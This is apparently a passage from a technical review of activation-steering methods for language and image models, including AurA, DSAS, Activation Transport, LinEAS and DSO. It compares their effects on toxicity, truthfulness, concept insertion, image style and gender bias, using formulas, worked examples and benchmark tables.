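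*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) includes AurA as a baseline on two 2024 models. AurA cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 2.12% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 1.90% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 0.2 points of the original. Nearly all the other methods reduced toxicity more, though several were only slightly better on Llama 3. The paper follows the set-up of Apple's Activation Transport study and may have copied its AurA scores from there, so it is weak evidence that AurA's results replicate independently.

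Newer methods reduce toxicity much further. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, used control theory to predict how a change in one layer will affect later ones, and adjusted the strength of the change to the model's current activations. This cut toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% on Llama 3 8B, with no loss on MMLU. On Gemma 2 2B, it cut them from 4.16% to 0.18%, but the perplexity of the generated text rose from 8.95 to 12.26. Their comparison did not include AurA.

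Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* that methods based on activation statistics, including AurA, may pick out signals that predict toxicity without causing it. They instead calculate which changes to the model's final internal state would most affect the probability of toxic words. They didn't test AurA. AurA's comparison with random neurons partly answers their objection, because damping the chosen neurons did reduce toxicity. But the comparison doesn't show that each chosen neuron contributes to toxicity, and some of AurA's loss of coherence could come from damping neurons that only react to toxic text.

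*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) also suggests that adjusting a small set of neurons would not be enough. The researchers examined models before and after direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers. They identified "toxic neurons" by a different method from Apple's and, in the original models, changed only those neurons' activations to their values after fine-tuning. These neurons, fewer than 0.05% of those in the feed-forward layers, accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. This favours AurA's approach of damping many neurons a little over silencing a few.

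### Steering only when it is needed

Suau and colleagues acknowledge that they tested AurA only on toxicity, although the formula applies to any concept that example sentences can define. They warn that this generality could lead to censorship tools. They also acknowledge that they left out the attention layers and applied the same damping to every input, even harmless ones such as trivia questions. They speculate that intervening only when necessary would better preserve the model's abilities.

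Suau and Rodríguez later tested that idea with two co-authors, but without Apostoloff. Their method, first released in December 2025, is the subject of Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. DSAS, as they call it, adds a gate to an existing steering method. In each layer, a simple classifier estimates from a token's current activations t how likely they are to come from toxic text. The estimate h(t) lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the intervention T:

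new activations = (1 − h(t)) · t + h(t) · T(t)

The token passes through unchanged at h = 0 and receives the full intervention at h = 1. The team trained the classifiers on just 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They averaged the activations over each sentence because it is often unclear which words make it toxic.

They added the gate to three steering methods: CAA, ITI and LinEAS. LinEAS is a later Apple method that learns its changes to all layers together. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. The table gives toxicity scores, in per cent, on prompts designed to provoke toxic answers.

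| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |

The gate helped in all nine comparisons, and the best gated method for each model also beat three rival methods that adapt their strength to the input. In a demonstration, the team steered a model away from mentioning bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxicity. Ungated CAA turned a continuation of "Once upon a time" into remarks about computer code, while the gated version continued the story. The gate did not improve the intervention itself, however. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, gated CAA avoided the fruit but produced nonsense about files and numbers.

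DSAS relies on a linear classifier to separate toxic from harmless activations, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that a poor classifier removes the benefit. They did not test DSAS with AurA. In principle, the two could be combined by multiplying each neuron's activation by 1 − h(1 − α), which leaves the activation unchanged when h is 0 and applies AurA's full damping when h is 1. But because h changes from token to token, developers could no longer write the intervention permanently into the weights. They would have to run the gate during generation, which adds a little computation.

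## Activation Transport: moving activations from one distribution to another

The earlier steering methods CAA and ITI add the same amount to an activation whatever its value, which can push it outside the range that occurred in training. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* that models are brittle enough for this to cause unwanted behaviour and weaken the steering. Their method, Activation Transport (AcT), instead compares each neuron's activations on source text (such as toxic sentences) and target text (such as harmless ones), and learns a map from the first distribution to the second.

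### Matching sorted values

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The best mapping is hard to estimate in many dimensions, but in one dimension it simply sends the lowest source value to the lowest target value, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on.

A full matching curve for each of a model's activations, which can number in the millions, would take too much storage, so the team fits a straight line, T(a) = ωa + β. They call this version Linear-AcT. For each neuron, they average the activation over the tokens of each sentence, sort the source values a₁, a₂, … and the target values b₁, b₂, …, and fit the line by least squares:

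ω = Σ(aᵢ − m_a)(bᵢ − m_b) / Σ(aᵢ − m_a)², β = m_b − ω·m_a

Here m_a and m_b are the source and target means. Suppose a neuron outputs 2, 4 and 6 on three toxic sentences and 2, 3 and 4 on three harmless ones. The means are 4 and 3, so ω = 4/8 = 0.5 and β = 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. The map sends 2, 4 and 6 to 2, 3 and 4. A mean shift subtracts 1 from each output and gives 1, 3 and 5, which have the right mean but too wide a spread.

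The formula in the paper's preprint (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) has the target's squared deviations in the denominator. In this example, that would give ω = 2 and outputs of −1, 3 and 7, doubling the spread instead of halving it. The published version has the correct formula.

If the source and target values have the same spread and shape, ω is 1 and Linear-AcT becomes a mean shift, which the team calls Mean-AcT. They found that toxic and harmless activations in Gemma 2 2B differ in spread.

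### From one neuron to a whole model

Steering one layer changes what the next layer receives, so maps fitted to the unmodified model would soon stop matching the activations in later layers. The team therefore fits the maps for the first layer, runs the sentences through the model again with those maps switched on, fits the second layer, and so on through the last layer. This steered the model more effectively than fitting all the layers at once.

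A few hundred sentences give little information about extreme activations, so when removing a concept, the team applies the map only to activations between the lowest and highest source values. In the example, an activation of 6 moves to 4, but an activation of 6.1 does not change. When adding a concept, they apply the map to all activations.

The intervention strength λ sets how far each activation moves:

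T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

In AcT, λ = 1 always means full transport. At λ = 0.5, an activation of 6 that full transport would move to 4 becomes 5. CAA and ITI also have a strength setting, but it multiplies the added amount and has no natural maximum, so users have to search for a good value for each model, layer and task.

Developers can merge Linear-AcT into a neighbouring linear layer, so the model runs no slower. This doesn't work with the range restriction, because the change then depends on the activation's value.

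### Earlier methods as choices of ω and β

Rodríguez and colleagues show that several earlier methods also have the form ωa + β. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each one at normal strength to the example above.

| Method | ω | β | 2, 4 and 6 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 0 | target mean | 3, 3, 3 |
| AurA | 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) | 0 | 1.33, 2.67, 4 |
| ActAdd | 1 | difference between two contrasting prompts | depends on the prompts |
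| CAA, and ITI's mean version | 1 | target mean minus source mean | 1, 3, 5 |
| ITI's classifier version | 1 | shift derived from a linear classifier | depends on the classifier |
| Linear-AcT | from the fit | from the fit | 2, 3, 4 |

AurA always shrinks activations towards zero, even if the harmless values lie elsewhere. If a neuron's output ranged from 11 to 13 on toxic text and from 8 to 10 on harmless text, the neuron would be a perfect detector of toxic text, and AurA would set its output to 0.

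The formula describes only how a single activation changes. The methods also differ in which parts of the model they change and in how they combine activations across a sentence's tokens. Expert units and AurA use the highest activation, ActAdd and CAA use the last token's activation, and AcT uses the average, which the team found more robust.

### Toxicity and truthfulness

The team prompted two 2024 models with 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts and measured the percentage of toxic continuations with a RoBERTa classifier. The table also shows the change in MMLU score in percentage points. ITI here refers to the classifier version.

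| Method | Gemma 2 2B, toxic (%) | Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, toxic (%) | Llama 3 8B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 | – | 5.80 | – |
| ActAdd | 3.96 | −0.1 | 5.57 | +0.2 |
| AurA | 2.12 | −0.1 | 1.90 | +0.2 |
| ITI | 0.74 | −0.5 | 1.60 | −0.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | −1.5 | 1.38 | −0.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | −1.8 | 1.35 | −0.8 |

Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma and 4.3 on Llama. But Mean-AcT, the simpler mean shift, did about as well and lowered MMLU scores slightly less. These results give no sign that matching the spread of the activations, the paper's main idea, helps reduce toxicity. When the team used a language model as a second judge, Linear-AcT did slightly worse on Llama than both Mean-AcT and ITI.

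The comparison uses each method's best layer type, and its best strength among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. Both AcT methods did best at λ = 1 but still needed a search over layers. The best place to intervene was after the normalisation layers (which rescale activations) in Gemma, and in the attention layers in Llama.

The factor of 7.5 also can't be compared with the factor of 2.2 in the AurA paper, because this test scores one continuation per prompt instead of 25. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* gives the same toxicity figures for AurA as the table, so it almost certainly copied them.

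Linear-AcT did slightly better than the other methods on TruthfulQA. It raised the share of questions on which the model gave the correct answer the highest probability from 21.1% to 26.0% on Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% on Llama. Mean-AcT raised it to 25.1% and 32.9%, and ITI to 24.5% and 30.1%. AurA made almost no difference.

### Adding concepts and controlling images

The team tested whether AcT can add a concept, using seven everyday ones such as football, cloud and church. For each, they took 700 sentences containing the concept as the target and 700 random sentences about other concepts as the source. Unmodified Gemma 2 2B continued the prompt "Once upon a time" with a passage about an old man collecting mushrooms. With the football map at λ = 0.5, it wrote about a woman who loved to play soccer on Saturdays, and at λ = 1 the whole passage was about football.

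At λ ≈ 1, the median share of sentences containing the concept was 87%. At higher values, the text deteriorated and the concept appeared less often. Mean-AcT peaked at about 2.5. ITI needed a setting of about 5 to match Linear-AcT, although its best setting for toxicity on the same model was 8. Linear-AcT was therefore no stronger than a well-tuned ITI, but its best setting was predictable, so users don't have to search for it.

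This predictability is more useful for images, where it is harder to measure whether an intervention has damaged the output. The team applied AcT to fast versions of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX, two models that generate images from text prompts by removing noise step by step. They used 2,048 photo captions as the source and the same captions with added style words as the target, for six styles including anime and watercolour. They measured the results with CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. On SDXL, full transport raised the share of images in the desired style from about 12% to 95%, while the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. ITI also worked, but its best strength differed between the models (2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX), and it tended to exaggerate the style and distort the content. AurA produced only noisy images.

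Image models also struggle with negation, so a prompt that ends "a pink elephant is missing" can produce a pink elephant. The team learned maps from captions that mention a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla to the same captions without the animal. As λ increased, the unwanted elephant gradually disappeared. ITI removed the animals only at strengths that destroyed the rest of the image. The test covered only three animals, and CLIP can miss faults that a person would notice.

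### Training all the layers together

Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge three limits of Linear-AcT. It assumes that a linear map is good enough, but such a map works poorly if, for example, a neuron's activations form several separate clusters. It also treats activations as independent of one another, and it can be only as good as the example sentences.

Some evidence suggests that the second assumption reduces performance. *SAKE* (2025) uses transport to edit individual facts in a model, with a linear map that also reproduces how the target activations vary together. On Llama 2 7B, this map scored 44.3 on one test, compared with 20.8 for a constant shift. The gain was much smaller on GPT-2 XL, where the score rose from 47.9 to 50.0.

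Another weakness of AcT is that it fits each layer without regard to how its changes will affect later layers. *LinEAS* (Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), Apple's main successor to AcT, addresses this. Apostoloff is not an author of the paper. Like AcT, LinEAS applies a scale and a shift to each activation, but it learns them for all the layers together. Training minimises the total distance between the steered source activations and the target activations across all layers. An optional penalty leaves most activations unchanged.

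With only 32 example sentences from each distribution, LinEAS cut toxic continuations on Gemma 2 2B from 4.00% to 0.73%, compared with 1.60% for Linear-AcT. It also beat Linear-AcT on two Qwen models, but not on DeepSeek 7B (2.30% versus 2.23%). On one of the Qwen models, the team could restrict the intervention to about 1% of the activations and keep the reduction in toxicity, and MMLU improved. Fitting LinEAS took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT.

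LinEAS maps are also easier to combine. When the team applied maps for two concepts one after the other, both concepts appeared in 19% of the sentences, compared with 1.3% for Linear-AcT and 17% when a prompt asked for both concepts. But Linear-AcT was better for single concepts, at 82% compared with 73%. In a study of image styles, ten participants preferred the LinEAS image to those from Linear-AcT and ITI in 63% of comparisons.

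### Tests outside Apple

Three Oxford researchers, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, ran the fullest independent test in *Steering by Influence* (2026). They applied AcT and LinEAS at λ = 1 to all layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than the Llama model Apple used.

| Test | Gemma, no steering | Gemma, AcT | Gemma, LinEAS | Llama, no steering | Llama, AcT | Llama, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
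| Toxic continuations (%) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| MMLU with toxicity steering (%) | 55.0 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 55.4 |
| Sentences with the added concept (%) | 1.8 | 70.8 | 54.4 | 3.5 | 25.1 | 28.7 |
| MMLU with concept steering (%) | 54.9 | 46.6 | 49.9 | 55.7 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA, correct answer ranked first (%) | 20.9 | 25.6 | 21.4 | 24.5 | 28.4 | 25.6 |

On Gemma, the results largely agree with Apple's. On Llama, AcT reduced toxicity by less than half and added the concept to only a quarter of sentences, so the effect of λ = 1 varies between models even though its definition is the same. Adding a concept also lowered MMLU scores by 8 to 13 points, much more than Apple's toxicity and truthfulness maps did. LinEAS usually did less damage, but it barely improved truthfulness.

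Dixon and colleagues also object that AcT gives every example equal weight, however well it expresses the concept. They instead give more weight to examples that they estimate contribute more to the model's representation of the concept. With weighted LinEAS, the share of continuations of Jigsaw comments that a language model judged toxic fell from 9.5% to 1.8% on Gemma and from 10.1% to 5.2% on Llama, with no loss on MMLU compared with ordinary LinEAS. With AcT, the same weighting lowered Llama's MMLU score to 27.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Dixon and colleagues also point to a 2026 method by Abdullaev and colleagues that addresses the straight-line limit by dividing activations into clusters and transporting between them.

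AcT also appears weak at adding the narrower concepts in AxBench. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) fitted Linear-AcT to 72 examples with each concept and 72 without, and reported a score of 0.187 on Gemma 2 2B when steering every layer. Steering a single layer scored lower, and both results were far below the 0.698 for prompting in the original AxBench study. The reproduction used about a tenth as many examples as Apple's concept experiment, which may explain part of the gap.

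### Steering towards equal outcomes

AcT and LinEAS both make a model's activations resemble those produced by a set of desired examples. This approach doesn't suit social bias well, because fairness depends on the pattern across many answers. If a photo shows a man and a woman who are both doctors, a model asked to identify the doctor can reasonably choose either, but it should choose each half the time.

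*DSO*, short for direct steering optimisation (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), therefore optimises the model's answers directly. The paper first appeared in December 2025, with Apostoloff as last author. DSO also learns a scale and a shift for each activation, but by reinforcement learning. For each occupation, the team works out whether the model more often follows the gender stereotype or goes against it. An answer in the more common direction earns −1 and any other answer earns +1. If the model usually picks the male doctor, picking the woman is rewarded until the two are equally likely. The method also penalises larger changes and caps how far the output probabilities can move, which is meant to protect the model's other abilities.

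The team measured bias by taking the absolute difference between the rates of stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers for each occupation, then averaging over occupations. This way, a preference for male doctors doesn't cancel out a preference for male nurses. They used pairs of photos to test five models that take images and text. The accuracy figures in the table come from pairs in which only one person has the occupation, and the DSO results are at full strength.

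| Model | Bias, no steering (%) | Bias, CAA (%) | Bias, ITI (%) | Bias, DSO (%) | Accuracy, no steering (%) | Accuracy, DSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 32.7 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 15.9 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 25.8 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 8.7 | 96.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.9 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 10.7 | 92.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 15.0 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 |

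DSO reduced bias more than the other methods on every model, while CAA made it worse on four of the five. The loss of accuracy varied widely, but lowering λ can avoid much of it. On Qwen 7B, a λ of 0.2 cut bias to 15.4% and kept accuracy at 95.7%. These results give much stronger support for steering against bias than *Bias after Prompting* did. DSO also uses one set of learned changes for all the occupations, whereas the 2022 gender experiment needed a different number of expert units for each context.

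On text-only pronoun questions, DSO cut bias in Qwen 2.5 3B from 60.4% to 5.9%, while a debiasing prompt cut it only to 50.7%. But with DSO the model also answered "don't know" to 45.6% of the questions that had a clear answer, up from 13.6%, so its reported accuracy of 99.7% can only cover the questions it answered. In the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, bias fell from 53.5% to 6.6% and "don't know" answers rose less, from 10.9% to 17.9%.

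Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the intervention as sparse because it can work with less than 0.005% of the model's parameters, though that still means changing 60% of the neurons in the normalisation layers. They did not compare DSO with AcT, LinEAS or fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewarding equal outcomes. The experiments treat gender as binary and cover only occupations. The team expects the approach to work for any behaviour a classifier can recognise, including toxicity, but has not yet tested this.
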